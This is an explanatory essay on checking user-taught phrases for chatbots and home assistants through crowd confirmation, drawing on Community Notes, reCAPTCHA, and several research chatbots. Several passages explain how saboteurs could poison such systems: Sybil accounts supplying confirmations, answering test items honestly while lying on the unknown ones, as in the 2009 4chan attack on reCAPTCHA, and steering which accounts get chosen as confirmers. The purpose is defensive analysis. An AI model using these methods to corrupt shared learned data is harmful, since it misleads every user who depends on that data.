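Choosing confirmers who differ from one another makes a shared mistake less likely. The social network X does something like this with Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's. An algorithm infers each rater's leaning from past ratings and displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, counted 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which 91,670, or 10.7%, were displayed. Many of the others get too few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), on X's own team,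 found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note needs about ten ratings in practice, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Among notes that reached a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026, Purnell found a median wait of about six hours, but one in ten took about 45 hours or more. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which covers late 2022 to mid-2024, reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost that status. These volunteers judge public arguments, so their pass rate is a poor guide to how often users would agree on household commands, but an assistant could borrow the idea by asking people in different regions what a phrase means.

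### One person with many accounts

Sybil accounts undermine the calculation because they let one person supply several of the K confirmations. The term comes from computer networks. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers store files or do work for each other. Such a system may keep copies of a file on several computers in case one is faulty or hostile. But each computer can identify the others only by the messages they send, so one hostile machine can pose as several and end up holding every copy.

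Douceur proved that one attacker can always pose as several users unless a trusted authority checks that each identity belongs to a separate machine, or unless conditions hold that no large network could meet. One of the proofs concerns a rule much like requiring K confirmations. If a computer accepts any newcomer vouched for by q identities it already trusts, then q hostile machines can get themselves accepted and vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Similarly, somebody with one account for teaching the chatbot and K more for confirming can get any lesson admitted, provided the assistant asks those accounts. But an admitted phrase, unlike an accepted identity, cannot confirm others, so getting one phrase admitted does not help an attacker get more admitted.

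A system can try to expose false identities by making each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes up most of a computer's power. Douceur showed that this works only if all the newcomers solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can solve them one after another and join under any number of names. A test at sign-up has the same weakness, because one person can open many accounts in turn. An ongoing cost, such as a subscription for each account, is harder to get around.

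The company behind a home assistant is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the authority, tying each account to a phone number, a payment card or a smart speaker it has sold. But Douceur warned that systems often rely on such checks without realising it, and lose them when something seemingly unrelated changes. One file-storage system told computers apart partly by their internet addresses, and a planned change to internet addressing would have removed much of that protection. Similarly, an assistant that counts each smart speaker as one person would lose its safeguard if the company released a free web version.

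Extra accounts can also block good lessons, and under the strict rule a single account is enough. In Laprevotte's offline tests of Community Notes, which has the same problem, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's existing rule. Adding an alternative rule cut this to 5.6%, but raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts could get displayed from 4.0% to 17.7%. A developer deciding whether one "no" or two should reject an example faces much the same trade-off. Larger groups can do more harm. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), coordinated raters could block all the helpful notes with a chosen leaning once they made up about 20% of all raters.

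### Random confirmers and volunteers

How much a saboteur gains from extra accounts depends on how the assistant chooses which users to ask for confirmation. Suppose a service has 10,000 honest users, and a saboteur opens four accounts, one to teach a false lesson and three to confirm it. If the assistant asks whoever next uses the lights, he only has to use them from those three accounts at a quiet hour.

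If the assistant instead picks three accounts at random, the chance that all three are his is about one in 167 billion. His lesson still has about a 0.1% chance of being accepted, almost entirely because honest people make mistakes. To pass the strict rule half the time, he would need about 33,600 accounts, more than three times the number of honest ones. If each account required a $30 speaker, his costs would rise from $120 to about $1 million. Random selection therefore protects better against Sybil accounts than any plausible increase in K, since raising K alone would require him to buy only one more speaker for each extra confirmation.

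But people can decline to answer, which brings back some of the trouble with volunteers. In the original example, suppose the hostile 5% always respond and honest users respond half the time. Hostile users then supply 9.5% of the answers. The share of wrong examples that pass the strict rule doubles to 0.6%, and the share of right ones that pass falls to 54%. The developer can limit this effect by keeping the question short and asking again later if an honest user is busy.

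An open invitation to review new phrases would be much worse. If hostile users were ten times as likely as honest ones to volunteer, they would make up about a third of the reviewers. Wrong examples would then pass 6.9% of the time and right ones only 20.5%. Honest volunteers can also be unrepresentative. Laprevotte points out that people who rate a Community Note have usually seen the post in their own feeds and may already hold views on its subject. X therefore also shows some notes to randomly chosen users and labels their ratings separately. A developer could use a similar sample to check whether the users who usually confirm an assistant's examples agree with everybody else.

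### How long a new phrase would wait

How long confirmation takes depends on how busy the service is. Suppose one session in 2,000 is suitable for asking about "kill the light", because the user has just done something with a light and is not in a hurry. Suppose also that half the users asked answer the question. A service with 10,000 sessions a day would then get 2.5 answers a day, enough for three confirmations in 1.2 days if everyone says yes. A service with 100 sessions a day would get one answer every 40 days and need 120 days for the same three confirmations.

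These figures are averages, and because suitable sessions come at irregular intervals, about one phrase in ten would wait more than 2.1 days on the busy service and more than 213 days on the quiet one. Requiring four confirmations and tolerating one refusal, which looked like the better choice earlier, would increase the average wait for a decision on a right example to 1.7 days or 171 days. This delay would matter little on the busy service, but on the quiet one Priya may have replaced her speaker before anybody else can use her phrase.

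The quiet service could save most of this time by asking users at random, whatever they are doing. Fewer would answer a question unrelated to their task. But even if only one in 20 did, 100 sessions a day would yield five answers, and three confirmations would take about 14 hours instead of 120 days. Random questions would be faster as well as safer, but would interrupt many more people. With so few new phrases to check, the company could also have an employee review them.

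A busy service has a different problem, because many phrases compete for the same users. At 2.5 answers a day, the assistant can settle only about one lighting phrase a day. If users teach it new ones faster, the queue will grow. Such a shortage can develop quickly. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that the number of notes submitted rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the total number of ratings hardly changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%.

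Miller and colleagues describe how X tries to use its raters' time well. Its program for writing notes with AI first predicts which posts are likely to end up with an accepted note. The program also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A home assistant could limit its questions in a similar way by asking first about phrases that several people have already tried. Phrases that only one household uses would stay on that household's account.

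## reCAPTCHA: accepting a reading when strangers agree

Thirteen years before Liu and Mazumder's proposal, a service called reCAPTCHA began asking strangers to transcribe words from old books and newspapers that software could not read. It accepted a reading only when several of them agreed. The users typed the words to get into a website, not to teach anything. reCAPTCHA collected more than a billion answers in its first year, and its designers measured the quality of the results.

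A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, usually by asking visitors to type distorted letters. In *reCAPTCHA*, published in *Science*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. They put this effort to use by replacing the random letters with words from scanned pages. By July 2008, more than 40,000 websites had signed up, and visitors had deciphered about 440 million words.

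### From unknown word to accepted reading

Two text-recognition programs first read each page. reCAPTCHA treats a word as suspicious if the programs disagree about it or it does not appear in an English dictionary. The programs read 99.74% of the other words correctly, so people need to check only the suspicious ones, about a quarter of the words in a typical book.

A visitor sees a suspicious word and a control word with a known reading, in random order, and has to type both. If the visitor gets the control word right, reCAPTCHA lets the visitor in and records the other answer as a plausible reading of the suspicious word. Otherwise it records nothing. reCAPTCHA also shows the suspicious word to other people, distorting it differently each time.

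Each person's answer counts as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. reCAPTCHA accepts a reading once it has 2.5 votes. The two programs together supply at most one vote, so at least two people must always type the same thing. In the chatbot proposal's terms, K is 2 if a program agrees with the people and 3 if neither does.

In one example from the paper, the system paired the word "morning" with the control word "overlooks". Suppose the programs had read "morning" as "moming" and "mornlng". The first visitor types both words correctly, which gives "morning" one vote. The second gets the control word wrong, so the answer does not count. The third types the control word correctly but enters "mourning" for the other word, so "mourning" also has one vote. When two more visitors type "morning", the word reaches three votes and goes into the digitized text. If one of the programs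 had read the word correctly, its half vote would have let the system accept "morning" one visitor sooner.

"Morning" would not become a control word, however, because a word qualifies only if the first three human answers match one another and differ from both programs' readings. The designers thus set a higher standard for words used to test people than for words that only went into a book. A chatbot developer might do the same, since a test question with a wrong answer on file would cause the system to ignore the people who answered it correctly.

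Visitors who cannot read a word can ask for another pair. If six people do this before reCAPTCHA accepts a reading, it discards the word as unreadable. This is a sensible way to treat "I don't know", which is little evidence of whether a particular answer is wrong. About 68% of words needed two human answers, 18% needed three, 7% four and 3% five. The remaining 4% took six or more, or proved unreadable.

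### The accuracy test

Von Ahn and colleagues measured reCAPTCHA's accuracy on 50 scanned articles from the *New York Times*, chosen at random from five years between 1860 and 1970. Two professionals transcribed the articles by hand, and a word counted as wrong if any of its letters was wrong. reCAPTCHA got 216 of the 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. A standard text-recognition program got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professionals had made 189 errors, which the researchers found and corrected when they checked each apparent mistake.

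The 99.1% accuracy covers the whole text, including the many words that no visitor saw. If a quarter of the words were suspicious, as in a typical book, visitors decided the reading of about 6,000. Even if all 216 errors were among those, only 3.6% of the visitors' readings would be wrong. The true share is probably much lower, because the most common errors arose before anyone voted, when the software missed a word or divided it in the wrong place. However, a final processing step raised the score by correcting mistakes that people predictably make.

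This is good evidence that a small K can work when people make ordinary errors. But a printed word has one correct reading, which nearly everyone who knows the language can see. People read the words well without seeing the surrounding sentence, whereas "it's too bright in here" needs its context. Agreement also requires people who can do the task. NDTV later reported that reCAPTCHA failed badly on handwriting, which von Ahn attributed to people no longer reading it.

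### The flood of false answers in 2009

In April 2009, users of the message board 4chan set out to manipulate *Time* magazine's online poll for the world's most influential person. They wanted the board's founder, known as moot, to win, and the first letters of the top 21 names to spell "Marblecake, also the game". Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) gives the fullest account. The group used automated programs to cast thousands of votes a minute, but the programs stopped working as soon as *Time* added reCAPTCHA.

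After failing to read the distorted words with software, the group tried to corrupt reCAPTCHA's data. They guessed which of the two words was the control word, typed it correctly, and entered "penis" for the other. They reasoned that if they did this often enough, many unknown words would be labeled "penis" and become control words. A program could then pass the test by typing "penis" every time.

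The designers had called poisoning infeasible in their 2008 paper. They calculated that an attacker guessing three control words at random would succeed once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. Those odds protect against a program that guesses, but the 4chan users could read the control words. They still had to work out which word was the control, and accounts differ on how well they managed it. According to Music Machinery, typing only the control word doubled their speed, while Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said that people were generally only so-so at spotting it.

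The flood apparently failed, and the group went back to voting by hand. A core team of about a dozen did most of the work, some of them for more than 40 hours. Moot came first, as *Time poll crowns 4chan founder moot ‘most influential person’* (Milian, 2009) reported, and the published ranking spelled out the message. This shows that determined people could pass a test meant to stop machines, but not that they corrupted any scanned text.

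The claim that the text escaped damage comes from the people who ran reCAPTCHA. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the service handled over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week, that it showed each word to several random users, and that the attackers would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to have any effect. Maurer added that the system had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. Neither published a count of false readings. The support team told Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, that the attackers typed about 200,000 CAPTCHAs by hand, but did not say how many contained the false word or mention any check of the digitized text.

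The arithmetic supports von Ahn's argument. Even if all 200,000 answers had contained the false word and arrived in one week, they would have made up only one answer in 2,000. The chance of an unknown word receiving three of them in a row would have been about one in 8 billion. The service settled about 150 million words a week, at roughly 2.6 answers per word, so the attackers would probably not have created a single false control word. With 100 times as many answers, they would have supplied 5% of the total and created roughly 19,000 false control words a week, unless the filters stopped them.

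A smaller service would have been much more vulnerable. If reCAPTCHA had received 400,000 honest answers a week instead of 400 million, the same 200,000 false ones would have been a third of the total, and one unknown word in 27 would have received three false answers in a row. The group did not need Sybil accounts, because reCAPTCHA accepted answers from anyone. It relied for protection on its size and on choosing the words at random, and few home assistants could expect so many honest answers.

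### A test question for each confirmer

Liu and Mazumder have the assistant ask other users about a taught example, but they include no way to tell users who have thought about the question from users who just want to dismiss it. A control word roughly separates the two. A home assistant could ask about a phrase it already understands, such as "dim the lamp", along with the taught phrase, "kill the light", and count the answer about the taught phrase only if the answer about the known one was right. The order of the two phrases should be random, as in reCAPTCHA.

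Suppose one user in ten taps at random on a list of four actions and everyone else answers the test question correctly. Three-quarters of the random tappers fail the test, and their share of the answers that count drops from 10% to 2.7%. The test works less well with yes-or-no questions, because someone who always says yes will pass any test whose correct answer is yes. To catch these people, some of the test questions would have to describe a wrong action.

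The developer could also use test questions to estimate the honest error rate, which the earlier calculations had to assume. Across more than a billion responses, people passed reCAPTCHA's test 96.1% of the time. Success rates ranged from 92.6% to 96.9% in countries where English is not the native language, and from 97.1% to 97.4% in English-speaking ones. If an assistant's users showed a similar gap, the developer would know whose answers about English phrases to treat with more caution. The overall rate is probably too high, however, because a word becomes a control word only if the first three people agree on it. People are likely to do worse on phrases that are still in the buffer.

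The 4chan users exposed the method's main weakness by answering the test word honestly and lying about the other. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on distributing small tasks to many people online, warns that a person with many accounts may likewise recognize the test questions and answer only those honestly. A home assistant would be especially vulnerable if its test phrases were all standard commands and its unverified phrases were all slang. The assistant could make the two harder to tell apart by testing people on slang it has already accepted.

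Tests also take effort. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that questions with known answers can be expensive to obtain and make extra work for the people who answer them. reCAPTCHA largely avoided both problems. It made new control words from its users' own answers, and its two words took 13.06 seconds on average, against 13.51 for a conventional test with seven random letters. Its users also had to answer to enter the website. A home assistant cannot reasonably make someone pass a test before it turns off a light, so every test question uses up some of the user's patience.

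A correct answer no longer shows that a person gave it. By 2014, software could read distorted text so well that reCAPTCHA's product manager, quoted by 9to5Google, said such text alone "isn't enough". Google retired the two-word version in 2018. Surveys face a similar problem with attention checks, questions meant to catch careless respondents. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites experiments in which language models passed these checks almost perfectly. For a home assistant, test questions can still catch careless users, but the company needs another way to keep out automated accounts.

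### Typing an answer instead of clicking yes

reCAPTCHA never asked anyone whether a smudged word said "morning". Visitors typed what they saw, without seeing the programs' readings or other people's answers. A match between two such answers is strong evidence, because there are many ways to get a word wrong and two careless people are unlikely to choose the same one. By contrast, three people who say yes without listening will always admit Daniel's label for "kill the light", whereas three who tap at random on a list of four actions will all pick his only once in 64 times.

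Research on copying data supports this reasoning. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in the computer entries for 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Some compared the entries with the sheets by eye or by reading aloud, while others typed the data again and checked any mismatches. Retyping was slower but substantially more accurate. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of four drug trials, cites earlier evidence that retyping remains superior even if the same person enters the data both times. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from producing the answer again from scratch, regardless of who does it.

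Commands are harder to compare than single words. If users describe in their own words what "kill the light" means, one may type "turn it off" and another "lights out", and the software has to decide whether they agree. Having users choose from a list of actions avoids this problem but makes chance agreement more likely. The assistant should shuffle the list for each person, as reCAPTCHA varied its distortions, so that hurried users do not all tap the same first option.

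A list also lets one question test several labels. Suppose the assistant admits the first action that three people pick. With the error rates assumed earlier, and every wrong answer going to Daniel's action, the assistant would admit Priya's 97.6% of the time, after an average of about 3.5 answers. If it asked about the two labels separately and rejected each at the second "no", it would admit hers 89.7% of the time and use about 5.6 answers in total. The list would admit Daniel's label more often, 2.4% of the time instead of 1.1%, but the 2.4% would fall if honest mistakes were spread over several actions.

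People answering blind can still make the same mistake independently, but their answers can show that a phrase has no single meaning. Users choosing from a list of actions for "it's too bright in here" would probably pick several different ones. A yes-or-no question about one action would hide that disagreement. reCAPTCHA responds to a split vote by asking more people, which makes sense for a printed word. For a home assistant, split votes could instead identify phrases it should not try to learn.

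## Two chatbots of 2017 that checked answers with other users

reCAPTCHA could insist on an answer because its visitors wanted to get into a website. A chatbot has no such hold over its users, who may stop talking to it if it asks too many questions. Ono, Takeda and colleagues (2017), in *Lexical Acquisition through Implicit Confirmations over Multiple Dialogues*, looked for a way to check new words with several people without asking any of them directly. The researchers, from Osaka University and the Honda Research Institute Japan, were building a Japanese chatbot that talks about food. They wanted it to learn what kind of food or drink an unfamiliar name refers to.

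Software, not a user, supplies this chatbot with the category of a new name. It guesses the category from the name's characters, and the chatbot uses people's reactions to judge the guess. The method therefore has to catch the software's errors, whereas Liu and Mazumder worried about careless or hostile users.

### Slipping a guess into the reply

The simplest check is a direct question, such as "Is nasi goreng Indonesian?" Ono and colleagues expected such questions to spoil a casual conversation, especially when the guess was absurd (mutton biryani as Italian food) or obvious (ravioli as Italian food). They instead used implicit confirmation, in which the chatbot makes a remark that assumes its guess is right and checks how the user responds. In one of their invented examples, a user praises tempura soba, the chatbot remarks that Japanese food is healthy, and the user agrees and mentions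 having had the dish for lunch. In another, a user brings up Philly cheesesteaks, the chatbot says it loves rare steak, and the user objects that a cheesesteak is a sandwich.

Some replies reveal much less. A user mentions baking pandoro, which is Italian, but the chatbot takes it for Japanese and says it sometimes wants Japanese food. The user replies "Me too," meaning only that they sometimes want Japanese food as well. If the chatbot counted this as a confirmation, it would wrongly learn that pandoro is Japanese, even though the user made no mistake.

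The researchers built a classifier that uses the user's messages before and after the remark to estimate how likely a guess is to be right. It checks whether each of eleven features is present. Some are signs of agreement or disagreement, identified from 15 affirmative expressions, such as "That's right", and 17 negative ones. Others concern the topic. If both messages contain the same word, the user has probably stayed on the same subject, which suggests that the remark fitted. If the second message names a different category, the remark probably didn't fit. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, weights each feature based on past examples and converts the total into a probability.

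Suppose the chatbot has wrongly classed sangria as *yogashi*, the Japanese term for Western sweets. A user writes, "I like sangria with its fruity taste." The chatbot remarks that yogashi have a rich taste, and the user answers, "I am talking about the alcoholic beverage." This reply counts against the guess because it names a category other than yogashi, but a program that looked only for agreement and denial would miss this evidence.

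### What one person's reaction is worth

To train and test the classifier, Ono and colleagues recruited 100 people online. Participants wrote a sentence about each of 20 foods and drinks, then responded to the chatbot's remark. They had a link to Wikipedia for names they didn't know. The researchers had chosen the guesses in the chatbot's remarks in advance and made half of them wrong. They excluded two people who typed only the given word or kept repeating the same sentences, which left 1,956 usable responses.

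| Features the classifier used | Right guesses accepted | Wrong guesses accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and denial only | 32.7% | 22.5% | 59.3% |
| All eleven | 75.9% | 32.0% | 70.3% |

Precision is the share of accepted guesses that are right. Accepting every guess would give 50% precision here, so words like "yes" and "no" were almost useless on their own. People agree out of politeness, and they often continue a conversation without saying yes to anything. The classifier did considerably better when it also used the topic, but it still accepted nearly a third of the wrong guesses.

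The feature with the largest weight was whether the user's first message, sent before the chatbot's remark, already named the category the chatbot guessed. If it did, the guess was usually right. This is useful evidence, but it is not really confirmation, because the user hasn't yet reacted to the guess. It would also be easy to exploit. A saboteur could write that sangria is his favourite Western sweet and wait for the chatbot to bring up yogashi.

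The 70.3% precision depends on the even split between right and wrong guesses. If the chatbot's guesses were right four times out of five, the same classifier would reach about 90% precision, since it would have fewer wrong guesses to accept. The acceptance rates are therefore better for comparing the classifier with the K-user rule. The 32% acceptance rate for wrong guesses corresponds to the false confirmation rate. It is more than twice the 14.5% assumed earlier for direct questions, even though nobody in this experiment was hostile.

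At those rates, simply counting confirmations would work badly. If the chatbot required three favourable reactions in a row, it would accept 3.3% of wrong guesses and 43.7% of right ones, assuming people's reactions were independent. The earlier calculation, for direct questions, gave 0.3% and 62.5%.

### Combining several people's reactions

Ono and colleagues made better use of the reactions by keeping the probability from each one instead of turning it into a yes or no. A second logistic regression calculates a confidence score from five numbers: how many people have reacted, the average, highest and lowest probability, and the share of probabilities that are at least 0.5. If the score passes a threshold, the chatbot stores the category. Otherwise it waits until another user mentions the word and tries again.

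Suppose three users react to the remark about yogashi after mentioning sangria, and the classifier gives their reactions probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.37, and only one of the three is above 0.5. The score stays low, so the chatbot doesn't store sangria as a Western sweet, but it doesn't discard the guess either. Like Liu and Mazumder's proposal, the procedure has no rule for dropping a guess, so the chatbot could go on mentioning yogashi to people who like sangria. The procedure also doesn't use the first user's correction, which supplied the right category.

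The method has no fixed K because the number of people consulted depends on the strength of the evidence. Two or more reactions gave better results than one. Adding people helped a lot up to about five, but made little difference by ten. This suggests that a rule with a small K could work, although the threshold matters as much as the number of people.

Ono and colleagues were willing to lose correct information to keep errors out of what the chatbot stored, so they also tried a threshold strict enough for 99.5% of accepted guesses to be right. This took at least five people. With five, the chatbot accepted only 17.5% of the right guesses, though that proportion rose as more people responded, and it would have accepted about 0.09% of the wrong ones. Under the earlier assumptions, direct questions with an honest error rate of 5% and three confirmations also let through 0.09% of wrong examples,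 but they let through 73.5% of right ones. A chatbot that avoids direct questions to be polite therefore learns much less from the same number of people.

These results rest on only 20 words. The researchers tested the method on people and words it had not seen in training. They also recombined the responses they had collected into up to 1,000 different groups for each word, which makes the averages steadier but adds no new words. The whole experiment produced only ten right guesses, so one or two easy ones could largely account for the 17.5%.

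Ono and colleagues also treat the responses as independent because each person talked to the chatbot separately. This prevented users from copying each other, but they could still share a misunderstanding. Everyone who wrote about a given food got essentially the same remark, and if a remark invites agreement, many people will agree with it.

The method worked best with only two of the five numbers, the highest and lowest probabilities. One strongly negative reaction could then hold the score down however many people agreed, much as a single "no" deletes a fact in KAD. The researchers did not test the method against hostile users.

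A working chatbot would ask people who had just mentioned the word to confirm its meaning, so a saboteur could get his own accounts chosen by having them mention it. He could do the same if the assistant asked whoever had just used the lights. Liu and Mazumder cite this experiment among earlier work on learning words in conversation, but do not use it when they propose the buffer.

### How many questions people will tolerate

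Ono and colleagues had assumed that implicit confirmation would annoy people less than direct questions, and two of them later tested this. In *User Impressions of Questions to Acquire Lexical Knowledge* (Komatani and Nakano, 2020), 104 people chatted with a bot about foods such as puttanesca. The bot might ask directly whether the dish was Italian, seek implicit confirmation by remarking that Italian food is perfect for a date, or ask an open question, "What is puttanesca?" The researchers deliberately put the wrong cuisine in some of the direct questions and remarks. After every three short exchanges, people rated how annoying the bot had been.

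The researchers adjusted the ratings because some people gave higher scores than others. In the table, 0 is a person's average rating and 1 is one standard deviation more annoying. The first column of figures gives the estimated effect of a single question, and the second gives the average rating when all three questions were of the same type.

| Type of question | Effect of one | Three in a row |
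|---|---|---|
| Remark with the right cuisine | −0.21 | −0.50 |
| Direct question with the right cuisine | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| Open question | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Direct question with the wrong cuisine | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Remark with the wrong cuisine | 0.28 | 1.43 |

So remarks were the least annoying method when the bot was right and the most annoying when it was wrong. Komatani and Nakano suggest that people felt the bot was ignoring them and changing the subject. When the bot told one person who wanted bouillabaisse "I like American food", the person asked what it was talking about. Repeating any type of question made it more annoying than its individual effects would predict, but those figures are rough because each type came up three times in a row only about ten times.

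By these estimates, a remark annoys people less than a direct question only if the bot's guess is right at least 71% of the time. Komatani and Nakano recommend remarks when the software is confident, direct or open questions when it isn't, and some variety in either case. A chatbot that checks taught examples would usually do better with direct questions, because it doesn't know which examples are wrong and because answers to remarks are much harder to interpret, even when the remarks are slightly less annoying.

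The K-user rule has the advantage of never needing to ask the same person twice about the same phrase, but people still tire of the total number of questions. With K at 3, two refusals needed for rejection, and one lesson in ten wrong, each taught phrase takes about 3.2 answers. If one user in ten teaches a single phrase, users answer about 0.3 questions each on average. If every user teaches ten phrases, each must answer 32 questions, and the chatbot must ask each user about 64 if people ignore half of them. A developer can therefore use a larger K where people rarely teach anything.

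### What the Osaka group did next

Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) combined the two lines of work in *User Impressions of System Questions to Acquire Lexical Knowledge during Dialogues*. They again found that repeating a question type annoyed people even when the bot was right, and that pooling several people's responses gave higher precision than relying on one person's.

These early bots used fixed sentences, which made their questions sound mechanical. Large language models can now phrase a question to suit the conversation, which may have changed how people feel about being asked. Komatani, Takeda and Nakano (2026), in *Question Types for Knowledge Acquisition in LLM-based Dialogue Systems*, repeated the comparison with a bot built on such a model. In 273 sessions with human users, the type of question made little difference to annoyance, and direct questions were no more annoying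 than remarks. But this time the bot's suggestions were always right, whereas a chatbot checking taught examples will inevitably suggest some wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether a better-written remark makes a wrong guess less irritating.

In the 2026 study, people responded correctly to 94.8% of direct questions, 93.5% of remarks and 82.0% of open questions. These figures seem to be only weak evidence against asking people to produce an answer without seeing a suggestion, as reCAPTCHA did, because every suggestion was right, and somebody who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score on the direct questions. Some of the errors on open questions were also only a matter of detail, such as saying that the dish khao man gai is popular in Southeast Asia when the expected answer was a country. A list of possible answers would prevent such mismatches.

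Users simulated by a language model did better than people on every type, with 99.9% correct responses to remarks and 94.2% to open questions. A developer who tested a confirmation rule only on simulated users would probably set K too low.

Language models should also be better than lists of expressions at interpreting what people say. In the 2026 study, a model classified each response as correct or incorrect, and a manual check of 100 classifications agreed with 96. That task was easier than the one in 2017 because the right answer was already known. A language model would probably interpret the complaint about sangria correctly, but it couldn't extract an opinion about pandoro from "Me too," which doesn't contain one.

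The group has also worked on systems that ask users fewer questions. University of Osaka's *Dialogue systems learn new words with fewer questions* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to decide when a question is worth the interruption. It is meant for nicknames, local slang and newly coined words, which a model trained on web pages may not know. The announcement from SANKEN (2025), the university institute behind the work, presents it as a step toward systems that "learn personally", an approach that suits a nickname only one family uses.

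### Curious Cat and the facts it already had

*Curious Cat* (Bradesko, Witbrock and colleagues, 2017) describes a mobile assistant of the same name that relies more heavily on stored knowledge. The assistant gives people information they want and collects new facts from them in the process. Its questions depend on the user's situation. For example, it might ask about a café's menu while the user is sitting there.

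The assistant starts with a large store of common-sense knowledge. A talk listed by VideoLectures (2014) introduces it alongside Cyc, a long-running attempt to write such knowledge in a formal language that software can reason with. Cyc contains facts so obvious that people rarely state them, such as that people can read books but books can't read people. A program with this kind of knowledge can identify what is missing from it. If its knowledge includes the fact that restaurants serve food but lists no dishes for a particular restaurant, it can ask what that restaurant serves.

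Curious Cat also checks whether users' answers are consistent with its knowledge base. This check doesn't involve other users, so it works immediately, however few users the service has, and a saboteur can't defeat it by opening more accounts. It can reject the claim that a restaurant serves bicycles, but it can't determine whether the restaurant closes at nine or ten, because both are possible. If a false closing time is already stored, the check may count against a user who supplies the true one.

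The third use of the knowledge base is to find the right people to communicate with. This differs from the K-user rule, which calls for random confirmers. Choosing people who are likely to know the answer should reduce honest mistakes, and it would help with regional expressions that most users have never heard. However, a saboteur could exploit the selection criteria. If the assistant prefers people who have visited a restaurant, the saboteur may only need to make several accounts appear to have been there.

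Bradesko and colleagues tried the assistant with real users around the world and estimated that the knowledge it gathered was true and useful 95% of the time. Using context to prompt people raised the number of facts each user contributed per day by 175%. A well-timed question may therefore help a confirmation system more than a disguised one, though people may be more willing to share a fact of their own than to check someone else's.

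At 95%, up to 50 facts in every 1,000 would be false or useless. That error rate is tolerable for restaurant tips, where a mistake means a wasted trip, but too high for commands that operate a house. The figure also applies to ordinary use, so we can infer little from it about how many lies the assistant would catch from someone who had thought about what it could check.

For home commands, the consistency check would work best before confirmation. An assistant could reject a label that sends "kill the light in the kitchen" to the oven, because the command names a light and the action doesn't involve one. It would then need other people only to catch mistakes like Daniel's, where the label fits the command.

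## Voxelurn and Alexa: treating use as confirmation

A chatbot can also judge a lesson without asking anyone, from what people do once the lesson is available. Voxelurn, a research program from Stanford University, let a community teach one shared language for building with coloured blocks. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, learns corrections from the way customers rephrase failed requests. Neither system keeps new lessons in an unverified buffer. People can confirm a lesson by using it only after the system offers it, so the first users run into any mistakes.

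### Teaching Voxelurn a palm tree

In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) gave Voxelurn a small programming language for adding, removing and selecting blocks. The language is precise but tedious. For example, building a column of three brown blocks takes the command "repeat 3 [add brown top]". Builders define new phrases to make it easier, using phrases the program already accepts. To teach "add palm tree", a builder might break it into "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here", then break each of these down further until everything is defined in terms of the original language.

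Voxelurn turns each definition into a more general rule. If someone defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", the program replaces the colour, direction and number with variables, so "add blue left times 5" works too. This sometimes fails. One builder taught "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" using steps that did not contain the numbers 3 and 9, so the program could not work out how to build a tower of another size. A confirmer who looked only at the original example would miss this fault, but people who tried the phrase with other numbers would soon find it.

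In Voxelurn, new rules take effect for everyone at once. When a builder types a phrase, Voxelurn lists possible results, and the builder picks one or rejects them all and teaches a new meaning. A bad definition therefore does little direct damage, because people can see what it would build before they accept it. Its main effect is to lengthen the list, and Wang (2017) points out in *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces Through Interaction* that a wrong rule that applies widely makes everyone consider more options. A home assistant that acts immediately lacks this protection. If it misunderstands a request and turns on a light, for example, people can object only afterward.

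### How a choice changes the ranking

Suppose one builder teaches Voxelurn that "add tree" means a palm, and another rejects the palm and teaches it a pine instead. When a third builder enters "add tree", Voxelurn ranks the two meanings. It scores each meaning by adding up the weights of its features, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the palm scores 2 and the pine scores 1, the palm has a probability of 73% and comes first.

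If the third builder picks the pine, the program makes that choice more probable by raising the weights of features that only the pine has and lowering the weights of features that only the palm has. If the palm's score moves to 1.6 and the pine's to 1.4, the palm still comes first, but its probability drops to 55%, and another vote for the pine could reverse the order. Choosing one meaning therefore counts against the others, whereas Liu and Mazumder's proposal gives refusals no such role. However, Voxelurn has no K. It never formally admits a definition, and a bad one can stay near the bottom of the list indefinitely.

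Several of the features record who wrote each rule, whether anyone has used it again, and whether anyone other than its author has. The program also learns a weight for each pairing of author and user, so a builder who often picks one person's definitions will see more of them near the top. This personal ranking lets two groups use the same phrase differently without either having to give up its meaning. For a phrase like "it's too bright in here", that would work better than a single meaning for everyone.

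### Three days with 42 builders

Wang and colleagues recruited builders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Seventy people passed a test of copying a given structure, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and taught Voxelurn 2,495 definitions, from which it derived 2,817 rules, compared with fewer than 100 in the original language.

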